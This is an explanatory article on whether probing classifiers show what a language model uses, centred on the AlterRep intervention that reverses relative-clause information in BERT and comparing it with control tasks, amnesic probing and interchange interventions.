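# Grusha Prasad's AlterRep and whether probing shows what a language model uses

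## What a probe's accuracy shows and what it leaves open

Probing tests what information a language model's internal activations carry. A researcher records these activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a sentence, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict a feature of the sentence from them, such as whether a word is a noun or is inside a relative clause. Probes often score very well, but their scores don't show whether the model itself uses the feature when it predicts words. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested whether the model BERT uses information about clause boundaries, using AlterRep, a method that reverses a feature inside the model. They found that probes could read the boundaries from every layer, but that only reversals in the middle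 layers shifted BERT's choice of verb as English grammar predicts.

### Layers, representations and probes

Most of the experiments in this debate used BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained at Google to fill in missing words. The training procedure randomly picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage and replaces most of them with a mask symbol. BERT then has to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides.

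BERT does this in stages called layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the standard version, BERT-base. Each of the twelve layers computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for the whole passage. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. The mask symbol's vector initially encodes little more than its position, but by the last layer it reflects the surrounding sentence. BERT turns that last vector into a probability for each of the roughly 30,000 entries in its vocabulary.

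Ravfogel and colleagues' paper includes the example "The skater the officers love ___ happy." BERT should give *is* a higher probability than *are*, because the subject is *skater*. The nearer noun, *officers*, belongs to the relative clause *the officers love*, and a model that misidentified where the clause ends could easily give *are* the higher probability.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT's sixth layer encodes the boundaries of relative clauses. She runs many sentences through BERT, records the sixth-layer representation of each word, and labels each word as inside or outside a relative clause. She then trains a linear probe, which learns a bias *b* and a vector **w** with one weight for each of the 768 numbers in a representation. For a representation **h**, the probe computes **w** · **h** + *b* and classifies the word as inside a relative clause if the result is positive.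 Training changes only **w** and *b*, not BERT's parameters. If the probe labels new words correctly, the sixth layer contains the feature, or something closely correlated with it, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Some researchers prefer a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a probe with one or more nonlinear layers, because a model might encode a feature in a way that no weighted sum can recover.

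A probe's accuracy may appear to be stronger evidence that a model uses a feature than it is. The researcher adds the probe, and BERT's later layers may not use the numbers it relies on. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of information left over from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. They add that a probe may detect something correlated with the feature instead of the feature itself, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Saying that a model uses a feature means that its prediction would change if the representation encoded the opposite value and everything else stayed the same. Measuring a probe's accuracy changes nothing in the model, so it cannot test that claim.

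### Control tasks

A more basic doubt is whether a high score reflects the representation at all. If a representation preserves the identity of every word, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any labelling of those words by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

For part-of-speech tagging it works as follows. The real task gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, the researcher draws a random tag for each word type, that is, for each distinct word in the vocabulary, keeping the overall tag frequencies similar to the real ones. *Dog* might come out as an adverb, and it then counts as an adverb in every sentence, whatever the context. A fresh probe of the same design trains on the same representations with these random labels.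 Nothing in English connects a word to its random tag, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising the tag that goes with it, and on words that it never met in training it can only guess. The last step is a subtraction:

control-task selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang ran the comparison on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT. Their results for part-of-speech tagging, in percent, were these:

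| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The probes score almost the same on the real task. On the control task, the large MLPs reproduced arbitrary tags for about 93% of words, so their 97.3% accuracy on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, though much less. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the one-layer MLP's accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by 12 points on the control task. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe by switching off random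 units during training, did not help here and lowered the two-layer MLP's selectivity to 3.4.

The two probes also made different errors. The MLP tended to tag *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the reference tag is singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP had found separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" and combined them, in which case the probe partly constructed the category itself.

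Control tasks help to show whether a probe's accuracy comes from information in the representations or from what the probe itself learned. They don't show whether the model uses that information, because every step takes place outside the model. If two models had identical representations at some layer, but only one had later layers that depended on part of speech, every figure in the table would be the same for both.

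Even for the narrower purpose, subtracting control accuracy does not cleanly remove the probe's own contribution, because success on the control task can depend on the model as well as the probe, even though the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, a model that predicts text from left to right. They rewrote the tagging task as a prompt and, in place of a classifier, trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that steers GPT-2 itself towards producing the right tag, with the model's parameters fixed. Prompting reached 94.28% on real part-of-speech tags, but it also reached 74.48% on the control task, against 69.58% for an MLP probe and 48.75% for a linear one. If control accuracy depended on the probe alone, resetting GPT-2's parameters to random values would not change it. After the reset, it dropped to 7.66% for prompting, 45.71%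 for the MLP and 35.76% for the linear probe.

The objection is sound but has limited force. GPT-2 cannot have encoded tags that researchers assigned at random after its training, but its representations plausibly encode word identity in a form that makes the tags easy to memorise. Hewitt and Liang had already seen this effect in ELMo. Their linear probe had higher accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), and they suggested that word identity is easier to extract from the first. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, and a difference in selectivity between two layers can come from accuracy on the linguistic task or on the control task.

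Selectivity can also be negative on some tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which tracks selectivity through the training of two Pythia models, reports negative values for two syntactic features: a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree and the length of its link to the word it depends on. These features depend on context more than on the word itself, so the random per-word labels are easier to decode than the true ones. Selectivity on both features still rose steadily during training, and a negative value does not prove that the model lacks the feature.

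### Features that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used the training data to test whether a model would encode a feature that could not help with its task. The task was natural language inference, in which a model receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a model choose between answers. They trained one set of models on these pairs and a comparison set on an equally large sample of the ordinary data. Then they froze the models, gave them new sentences in both tenses, and trained a probe to predict the main verb's tense. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and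 of the object. The words that carried the feature in the probe's training sentences did not appear in its test sentences, which rules out the kind of memorising that control tasks measure.

The probes did about equally well on both sets of models. For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probe identified tense with 82.79% accuracy when the network was trained only on past-tense data and 82.93% when it was trained on ordinary data. Guessing the tense would give 50%. The corresponding figures were 78.81% and 79.53% for subject number, and 75.48% and 76.11% for object number.

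Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the ready-made word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same network on the full data from random word vectors, tense accuracy fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. Someone who probed only the finished inference model could easily have credited inference training with knowledge that was there before it began. But the embeddings don't explain all of it, since the past-tense and ordinary models still scored 63.07% and 63.75%, both above chance, when they started from random vectors.

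A clearer example comes from an artificial task in which the "sentences" were strings of letters, and the second followed from the first if both began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The experimenters inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it in the model's representations well above chance. With smaller representations, accuracy on the main task stayed the same while the probe's accuracy dropped, which suggests that models encode irrelevant features partly because they have spare capacity.

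An automatic parser filtered the sentences by tense, and its labels agreed with reference labels about 89% of the time, so some sentences in other tenses probably slipped through. The models were also recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, whereas BERT is a transformer. More importantly, BERT is trained to predict words, and tense and number plainly help with some of those predictions. The general lesson that a model can encode a feature without needing it still applies to BERT, but it leaves open the more specific question of whether the encoding of a feature at one particular layer affects one particular prediction.

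### Decoding and use in current models

Probes can still find information in larger models that the models' answers don't reflect. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer picked out the right answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model answered incorrectly, 37 times the chance rate.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's activations into 16,384 component features and ranked them by how closely they align with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's True/False answer responds to them. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the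 probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, so the probe-only features probably do affect the answer. Still, the weights of this accurate probe were a poor guide to which features affected the model's answers.

For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Barez and colleagues point out that a safety filter that flags a dangerous hidden behaviour needs only the information to be present. For claims about how a model works, they recommend reporting control-task baselines and then intervening, for instance with amnesic probing, which removes a feature and measures how the predictions change.

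Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, combine control probes with an intervention. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks and stored the representations along the way. Then they told the models to answer the same questions immediately, and replaced the representation at the end of the prompt with a stored one. This method is called activation patching and is related to the interchange interventions used on BERT. They labelled a stored representation "recovering" if the model answered correctly with it and "failed" if it didn't. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the representation alone.

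Representations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two kinds of control probe. One learned a random label fixed for each position, much as Hewitt and Liang fixed one for each word. The other trained on the true labels, shuffled among representations at the same position. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random representation that recovers the answer above a random one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On LLaMA, the real probe averaged 0.836, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the controls. On Qwen, it averaged 0.796, compared with 0.599 and 0.532.

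The causal evidence here comes from the patching, because a representation that leads the model to the right answer must contain something the model can use. The probe shows that a linear classifier can recognise such representations, and the controls show that position alone does not explain its success. But the probe's weights pointed in a rather different direction from the one along which the two classes differ. On LLaMA, the median cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.30, where 1 would mean the same direction. A classifier can give weight to some numbers merely to cancel noise in others, which is why Mehrafarin and Konstas built their later interventions from class averages. The same concern applies to AlterRep, as it does to any method that edits representations along directions found by classifiers.

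## How AlterRep reverses a feature and what it found in BERT

AlterRep builds on a procedure for finding the directions that probes rely on, which Shauli Ravfogel and others at Bar-Ilan University published in 2020. It also uses sentence templates from a 2019 study by Grusha Prasad, then a doctoral student of Tal Linzen's in cognitive science at Johns Hopkins University. Ravfogel and colleagues presented the combined method at the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning in November 2021. Ravfogel is listed first, but a note on the paper credits him and Prasad equally, as does Prasad's curriculum vitae (Prasad, 2026). Prasad now teaches computer science at Colgate University.

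*Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen, 2019) ended with the question that AlterRep takes up. The study borrowed a technique from psychology. After reading several sentences with one structure, people process further sentences with that structure more easily. Prasad and her co-authors trained 75 recurrent language models further on 20 sentences with one structure, then measured how much better the models predicted 50 new sentences with the same structure or a different one. A large improvement suggested that a model represented the two structures similarly.

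Different types of relative clause made one another less surprising to the models, more so than matched sentences without a relative clause did. But models with no earlier training showed the same grouping to the same degree, so the presence or absence of particular words could account for it. Models that represented relative clauses more similarly also did no better at choosing between singular and plural verbs after them. Prasad and colleagues suggested that either the similarity was too weak to help or the models didn't use it when choosing a verb. Telling these explanations apart requires changing what a model encodes about the clause and checking whether its choice of verb changes.

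### Relative clauses and attractors

A relative clause describes a noun. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the relative clause *the officers love* describes *skater*. The noun *officers* is an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the true subject and may cause the verb to take the wrong form.

A model can often get agreement right without any grasp of clauses by matching the verb to the nearest noun, which is often the subject. This shortcut and the grammatical rule give different verb forms only when the sentence has an attractor, a noun nearer the verb that differs in number from the subject, such as "elephants" in "My newt near the elephants runs". *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) uses such sentences to contrast the two rules. When the training sentences fitted both, the transformers in that study systematically generalised by the shortcut.

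If BERT uses clause boundaries to find the subject in the skater sentence, an AlterRep change that wrongly places the missing verb inside the clause should make BERT match the verb to *officers*, increasing errors. A change that firmly places the verb outside the clause should reduce errors.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied this prediction to five types of relative clause. In terms of the skater sentence, they are:

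| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | The skater that the officers love ___ happy |
| Reduced object | The skater the officers love ___ happy |
| Subject | The skater that loves the officers ___ happy |
| Passive | The skater that was loved by the officers ___ happy |
| Reduced passive | The skater loved by the officers ___ happy |

The prediction follows from English grammar for the first two types, where *officers* is the subject inside the clause. In the other three, the skater is the one who loves or is loved, so a verb inside the clause would also be singular, and grammar gives no reason to expect more errors. The paper predicts them anyway, assuming that BERT would match the verb to whichever noun is in the same clause. Its main results are averages over all five types.

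### Finding the feature subspace

Before editing clause information, AlterRep locates it with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues designed INLP in *Null It Out* (2020) to remove information such as gender from word vectors.

INLP starts with an ordinary linear probe. Let **w** be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The number **w** · **h** measures how far a representation **h** extends in the probe's direction, and subtracting that part gives

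**h**′ = **h** − (**w** · **h**) **w**

Now **w** · **h**′ = 0 for every word, so this probe has nothing left to work with. Usually a new probe can still predict the feature from some other direction. INLP therefore trains a second probe on the edited data, subtracts its direction too, and carries on. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. After *m* rounds, the *m* directions span the feature subspace, and any representation splits into two parts:

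**h** = **n** + *c*₁**w**₁ + *c*₂**w**₂ + … + *c*ₘ**w**ₘ

Here **n** is the part in the nullspace, and each component *c*ᵢ is **w**ᵢ · **h**.

The choice of *m*, the number of INLP rounds, is a compromise, because too few rounds miss directions that carry the feature and too many pick up directions that have little to do with it. Running 768 rounds would return BERT-base's whole representation space. Ravfogel and Prasad's team used eight.

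The nullspace may still contain information about the feature that linear probes can't detect. In a test on gender in word vectors, *Null It Out* reports that 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

### Flipping the signs

Keeping only **n** would delete the feature, which is how amnesic probing works. AlterRep puts the feature part back with signs of the experimenter's choosing. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if *c*ᵢ is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative, and let α be a positive number that sets the strength of the edit. The two counterfactual representations are

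outside the clause: **h**⁻ = **n** + α Σ (−1)^*s*ᵢ *c*ᵢ**w**ᵢ

inside the clause: **h**⁺ = **n** + α Σ (−1)^(1 − *s*ᵢ) *c*ᵢ**w**ᵢ

The exponents only determine which components change sign. Every component becomes −α|*c*ᵢ| in the "outside" version and +α|*c*ᵢ| in the "inside" version.

If there are just two directions and a masked verb has components −1.5 and 0.5, the first probe classifies the verb as outside the clause and the second, less decisively, as inside. With α = 4, the "outside" version has components −6 and −2, because the first keeps its sign, the second flips, and both grow fourfold. The "inside" version has components 6 and 2. The nullspace part **n** is the same in the original and both versions.

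Ravfogel and colleagues prove that after the edit, every original probe gives the intended output. The proof depends on the directions being at right angles, so that flipping one component doesn't change the others. It also assumes that a probe's output is the sign of **w** · **h**, with no bias term. A bias would shift the dividing line away from zero, so a very small component could end up on the wrong side.

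The two edits differ in size. When a component is already negative, as it should be for a verb outside the clause, the "inside" edit moves it by (α + 1) times its size and the "outside" edit by only (α − 1) times. At α = 4, the edits move it by five and three times its size. Their effects might therefore well differ somewhat in strength even if BERT treated both directions alike.

### The experiment

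The training data came from Prasad's templates. It had 4,800 sentences for each of the five clause types, plus two sets of the same size with nearly the same words but no relative clause. In "My cousin that liked the book hated movies", the words *that liked the book* counted as inside the relative clause. The outside examples came from the rest of such sentences and from matched ones like "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". Because a word like *book* was an inside example in one sentence and an outside example in another, a probe could not succeed by memorising words. INLP ran separately for each clause type.

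All the training verbs were in the past tense. Present-tense verbs such as *loves* and *love* show whether the subject is singular or plural, so probes trained on them might have learned number as well as clause membership. Flipping those probes' directions could then have changed the verb's number directly, rather than through clause boundaries.

The team tested BERT on sentences from a dataset that Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen had published in 2018 and added matching passives, giving 1,750 sentences per construction. The masked verb was always *is* or *are*. BERT processed each sentence as usual up to the chosen layer. The team then replaced only the masked verb's representation with its counterfactual version and let the remaining layers run. They repeated this for each layer.

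Prasad and her colleagues measured the probability of error, which is the probability of the wrong verb divided by the combined probability of *is* and *are*. If BERT gives the correct verb *is* 0.30 and the wrong verb *are* 0.10 in the skater sentence, the probability of error is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. This measure can detect a shift in preference even when BERT still favours the same verb.

### What changed, and in which layers

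The probes were more than 90% accurate for every clause type in every layer after the initial word embeddings, but in BERT-base the edits had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8 of 12.

Before any edit, the average probability of error on sentences with attractors was 8%. The "inside" edit raised it by at most 14 percentage points, in layer 7. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, in layer 6, and the error bars before and after that edit overlapped. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the small decrease to the fact that BERT already preferred the right verb in 95% of the sentences. On just the sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the "outside" edit lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points, again in layer 6. It switched BERT's preference to the correct verb in up to 30% of these cases.

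The 16-point drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because every sentence in that group started with a probability of error above 50%. An edit that only obscured the verb's number would also have lowered the average. The comparison with random edits could have addressed this, but it covers the full sets of sentences, not this subset. The 14-point rise does not have this problem, but it brings the average probability of error to only about 22%, so BERT still favours the correct verb most of the time. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) interpret effects of this modest size to mean that linear encodings influence BERT's behaviour but other representations mainly determine it.

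Edits using directions learned from one type of relative clause also shifted BERT's verb predictions after other types in the same way, though by less. Ravfogel, Prasad and their co-authors conclude that BERT represents relative clauses partly as a single category and partly type by type. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) also found shared structure across seven constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual place, including relative clauses, questions and clefts ("It was the skater that the officers loved").

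The pattern held, with more noise, in most other sizes of BERT:

| Model | Layers | Numbers per representation | Layers with the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 12–17 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 5–8 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 4–5 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 2 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 3 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | none |

Random edits affected the smaller models more, so the team counted a layer only if the clause edit had a larger effect than random edits did. In BERT-medium, BERT-small and BERT-mini, the evidence is that the "inside" edit raised errors. When a model has only four layers, an effect in layer 2 or 3 is little evidence about whether the middle of a network is special.

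### Layers where nothing happened

Ravfogel and colleagues warn against concluding that BERT ignores clause boundaries outside the middle layers. AlterRep edits along straight lines, but BERT's layers are nonlinear, so a later layer might transform the edited representation in ways that linear methods do not capture. A negative result may therefore only mean that the edit missed the form in which BERT uses the information, although a positive result is still evidence that the information matters.

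The early-layer results also call for caution because the edit changes only the masked verb's representation. Later layers still receive the unedited representations of *skater*, *officers* and *love*, and could recompute the clause boundary from them. An edit in layer 2 might therefore fail even if BERT does use the information.

The late layers are easier to interpret. Hao and Linzen edited subject number in the same sentences and found that, by layers 10 to 12, BERT relied only on what was encoded at the verb's position. By then, the masked verb has probably already received its number, so information about where the clause ends comes too late to affect it. A poor edit is also a less likely explanation here, since Canby, Davies and colleagues rated AlterRep the most reliable of the methods they compared in these same three layers in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024).

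### What the controls rule out

Any large enough disturbance might disrupt a model's grammar, so the team repeated the procedure with ten sets of random directions in place of the probes' directions. In BERT-base these edits produced at most very small changes, which did not follow the predicted pattern. The effect therefore depends on which directions one edits, not just on how many. However, the control does not equalise the size of the edits, which depends on how far a representation extends along each direction.

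The team also tested sentences without attractors, which show whether the edit damages agreement in general. In "The officers that love the skaters ___ nice", both nouns are plural, so the verb should be *are* wherever the clause ends. The edits had no significant effect there, in "The officer ___ nice", or in "The bankers knew the officer ___ nice", which has a different kind of embedded clause. The team would have expected a change in that last sentence if BERT encoded all embedded clauses alike.

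These controls hold only for moderate edits. At α = 8, and to a lesser degree at α = 6, errors also rose somewhat in the control sentences, though much less than in sentences with attractors. Prasad and her coauthors suspect that a large α pushes representations too far from anything BERT normally produces. The problem did not appear at α = 4, the value they used.

The past-tense training data make it unlikely that the edits changed number directly, although the full passive contains *was*, which marks number even in the past tense. The templates also guard against this. As Prasad and colleagues described them in 2019, each noun slot held a plural 40% of the time, inside or outside the clause, so a noun's number could not help a probe tell the two apart.

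### Could a correlated feature explain the effect?

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on a merely correlated feature even when the intended feature alone would classify every training example correctly. Their proof covers classifiers that choose the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples. If a correlated feature also predicts the right class for those examples, tilting the boundary towards it widens the margin, so the classifier uses that feature too. AlterRep's probes are support vector machines, which are classifiers of this kind. The proof also assumes that the two features occupy separate coordinates, which is probably untrue of BERT, but they made this assumption to make the probe's task easier.

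AlterRep's own results contain a small sign of such contamination. When the team used 32 or 64 directions instead of eight, editing the initial embeddings changed agreement in control sentences. The mask symbol's initial embedding carries no information about the surrounding sentence, so clause boundaries cannot be the cause. Ravfogel and colleagues mention the possibility of spurious information there but do not explore it.

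A more serious candidate is whether a verb's subject is the nearest noun before it. In all five clause types, this is true of the verb inside the relative clause and false of the main verb that follows. The matched sentences without relative clauses weaken but do not remove this correlation, because *cousin* directly precedes *liked* there and the verb still counts as outside. If the eight directions partly encoded this information, the "inside" edit would push BERT towards the nearest noun. Errors would rise with attractors but not in the control sentences, where the nearest noun always has the same number as the subject. The edit would also carry over between clause types, and it would raise errors after subject and passive relatives, where there is no grammatical reason for them.

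The results therefore show that something closely tied to clause membership affects BERT's choice of verb in the middle layers, but they do not distinguish clause membership itself from a preference for the nearest noun. The experiment's control sentences include none like "The skater near the officers ___ happy", which has an attractor but no relative clause. If the "inside" edit also raised errors on such sentences, the preference for the nearest noun would be the better explanation.

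## Removing a feature or swapping activations instead

AlterRep changes a feature's value inside the model. Amnesic probing deletes the feature to see what the model gets wrong without it. An interchange intervention replaces an activation with one that the same model computed for another input. Both methods are older than AlterRep.

### Deleting the feature

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to find out which linguistic features BERT needs to predict words. Amnesic probing starts as AlterRep does, but sets every component in the feature subspace to zero instead of choosing its sign. A masked verb with components −1.5 and 0.5 ends up with 0 and 0, whereas AlterRep would give it either −6 and −2 or 6 and 2. Setting α to 0 in AlterRep's formulas gives the same result.

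Elazar's team kept running INLP past eight rounds, until a new linear probe did almost no better than always guessing the most common label. Each round removes about as many directions as the feature has labels, so removing a feature with many labels also removes a large part of BERT's 768-dimensional space. The table gives results for the last layer, in percent. Before any edit, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

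| Feature | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, feature removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (a word's grammatical relation) | 738 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
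| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Removing information about coarse part of speech lowered the model's accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%. Removing information about phrase boundaries raised the model's accuracy very slightly, even though probes could detect those boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries despite this result. In these runs the words were visible to BERT, so it only had to reproduce them. When the team masked the words, accuracy started at 57.71%, and removing phrase starts and ends lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. When the team removed the information from earlier layers, the effect was largest in layers 5 to 7, close to the layers where AlterRep's clause edits worked. BERT probably no longer uses the information by the last layer.

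Across the six features, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss in word prediction (p = 0.871). But with only six features, a correlation would have to be very strong to be distinguishable from chance. Elazar and his co-authors also warn against ranking features by importance when removing one takes 22 directions and removing another takes 738. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that probe accuracy doesn't always reflect how much the model uses a feature.

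After part of speech was removed, BERT also made the errors one would expect from a model that had lost information about word class, and general damage would not obviously produce them. Its accuracy on masked words fell from 78.01% to 4.28% for conjunctions and from 82.29% to 16.64% for determiners, but only from 42.91% to 34.26% for nouns. In the sentences the team inspected, BERT replaced *and*, *of* and *a* with *rotate*, *say* and *final*. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 before the removal and 3,982 after it.

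### Two checks on removal

Any deletion might hurt a model, so the first control deletes the same number of random directions. This control works well for coarse part of speech, where random deletion lowered accuracy by under 5 points and INLP's deletion lowered it by 32. It is much less useful for dependency labels, because removing 738 of 768 directions ruins word prediction whichever directions they are. With masked words, random and targeted deletion both left accuracy at 4.67%.

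The second control tests whether the intervention is selective. INLP may remove other features that correlate with the target, so Elazar and colleagues appended the true label to each edited representation, as a vector of 32 numbers, and trained BERT's output stage to use it. If the label alone restores performance, losing the label is enough to explain the drop. Accuracy recovered to 97.26% for coarse part of speech but only to 73.78% for dependency labels, and to 20.46% for dependency labels with masked words. INLP had evidently removed much more than the labels, which they attribute partly to the number of directions. Even a full recovery would not prove that INLP removed only the label, because the label may compensate for other losses. Appending labels raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

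INLP can also leave enough of a feature behind for later layers to rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with words visible, probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. The researchers therefore describe the deleted information as an approximation of the feature and advise caution about causal conclusions.

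### Separate encodings of number

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, avoided some of these difficulties by choosing a task that requires the feature. BERT had to choose between *goes* and *go* in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", a choice that depends on the subject's number. They removed number from BERT's representation of either the subject noun or the masked verb, using directions from probes trained on nouns, verbs, or both.

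The directions mattered only at words of the class they were learned from. Removing noun directions from the subject hurt agreement, but removing them from the masked verb had little effect. Removing verb directions from the subject had no effect. BERT therefore uses largely separate encodings for the two word classes, although a probe trained on both read number almost perfectly, which would suggest a shared encoding. Removing that probe's directions from the masked verb hardly affected BERT's choice, so an accurate probe can find directions that the model does not use at a given position. The mismatched removals also serve as a control, showing that deleting directions of this kind does not harm BERT in general.

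Removing grammatical number from the subject hurt performance only up to layer 8, and removing it from the masked verb did so only in the last few layers. Lasri and colleagues conclude that number passes from subject to verb between layers 3 and 8. AlterRep's effective layers, 5 to 8, lie within that range, as expected if clause boundaries help determine which noun's number reaches the verb. Much of the information travels indirectly, since preventing the verb's position from drawing on the subject lowered accuracy by about 10%, while preventing every position from doing so lowered it by up to 40%.

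### Swapping activations

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain interchange interventions using a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores their sum at a location *L*₁, and then adds the third. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activation at *L*₁. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3), replacing the activation at *L*₁ with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, the network should add 4 + 5 from the first input to 3 from the second and output 12. An output of 6, the sum of 1, 2 and 3, would suggest that *L*₁ plays no part in the answer, and an output of 15 would suggest that it already holds the total of all three numbers.

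The prediction of 12 comes from a small causal model, in effect a program with two intermediate variables:

*S*₁ = *x* + *y*,  *w* = *z*,  output = *S*₁ + *w*

Setting *S*₁ to 9 while the program runs on (1, 2, 3) gives 12. If the network's output matches the program's after this kind of swap for every pair of inputs, then *L*₁ plays the same causal role as *S*₁. If the same holds for *w* and some location *L*₂, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that each of its variables corresponds to a part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect as changing that part. With inputs from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 triples, so a complete test of one variable requires a million ordered pairs.

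The example also shows how a probe could mislead. If the swap yields 12, the 6 in (4, 5, 6) did not affect the output, so the network does not use *L*₁ as a source for *z*. A probe might still read *z* perfectly well from a trace of it in the activation at *L*₁.

Geiger's team then tested a BERT model they had trained on a difficult artificial set of language-inference problems, full of quantifiers and negation. It answered 88.5% correctly. Their causal model compares the two sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results. One of its variables is the relation between the two object noun phrases, such as *angry baker* being more specific than *baker*. For each candidate location in BERT, the team swapped activations between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and checked whether BERT's answer matched the causal model's. Many swaps failed, so they searched for the largest group of examples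 in which every swap succeeded in both directions.

Probes detected the noun-phrase relation at nearly every location tested, and subtracting control-task accuracy did not change this result. Swapping activations showed that the relation was causally relevant in only a few places. The effect was strongest in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object.

Picking the group of examples after seeing which swaps worked favours the hypothesis, and the causal model describes BERT only on that group. Selection alone cannot explain the result, though, because the same search found much smaller groups in a recurrent network that scored only 46%. The failed swaps also need careful interpretation, because if BERT stores the relation in two places and either copy is enough, swapping one of them will change nothing.

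### What each design can establish

| | Amnesic probing | AlterRep | Interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter supplies | Feature labels and a task to measure | Feature labels and a prediction of how each value should change the output | Pairs of inputs and a causal model that predicts the output of each swap |
| Could the edited activation arise from a real input? | Usually not, since part of the space is blank | Doubtful at α = 4, since every component is four times its normal size | Yes, though perhaps not together with the activations around it |
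| What a positive result shows | The prediction depends on something in the deleted directions | The prediction follows the value assigned to the feature, or to a close correlate | The activation acts as a variable of the causal model, for the pairs tested |

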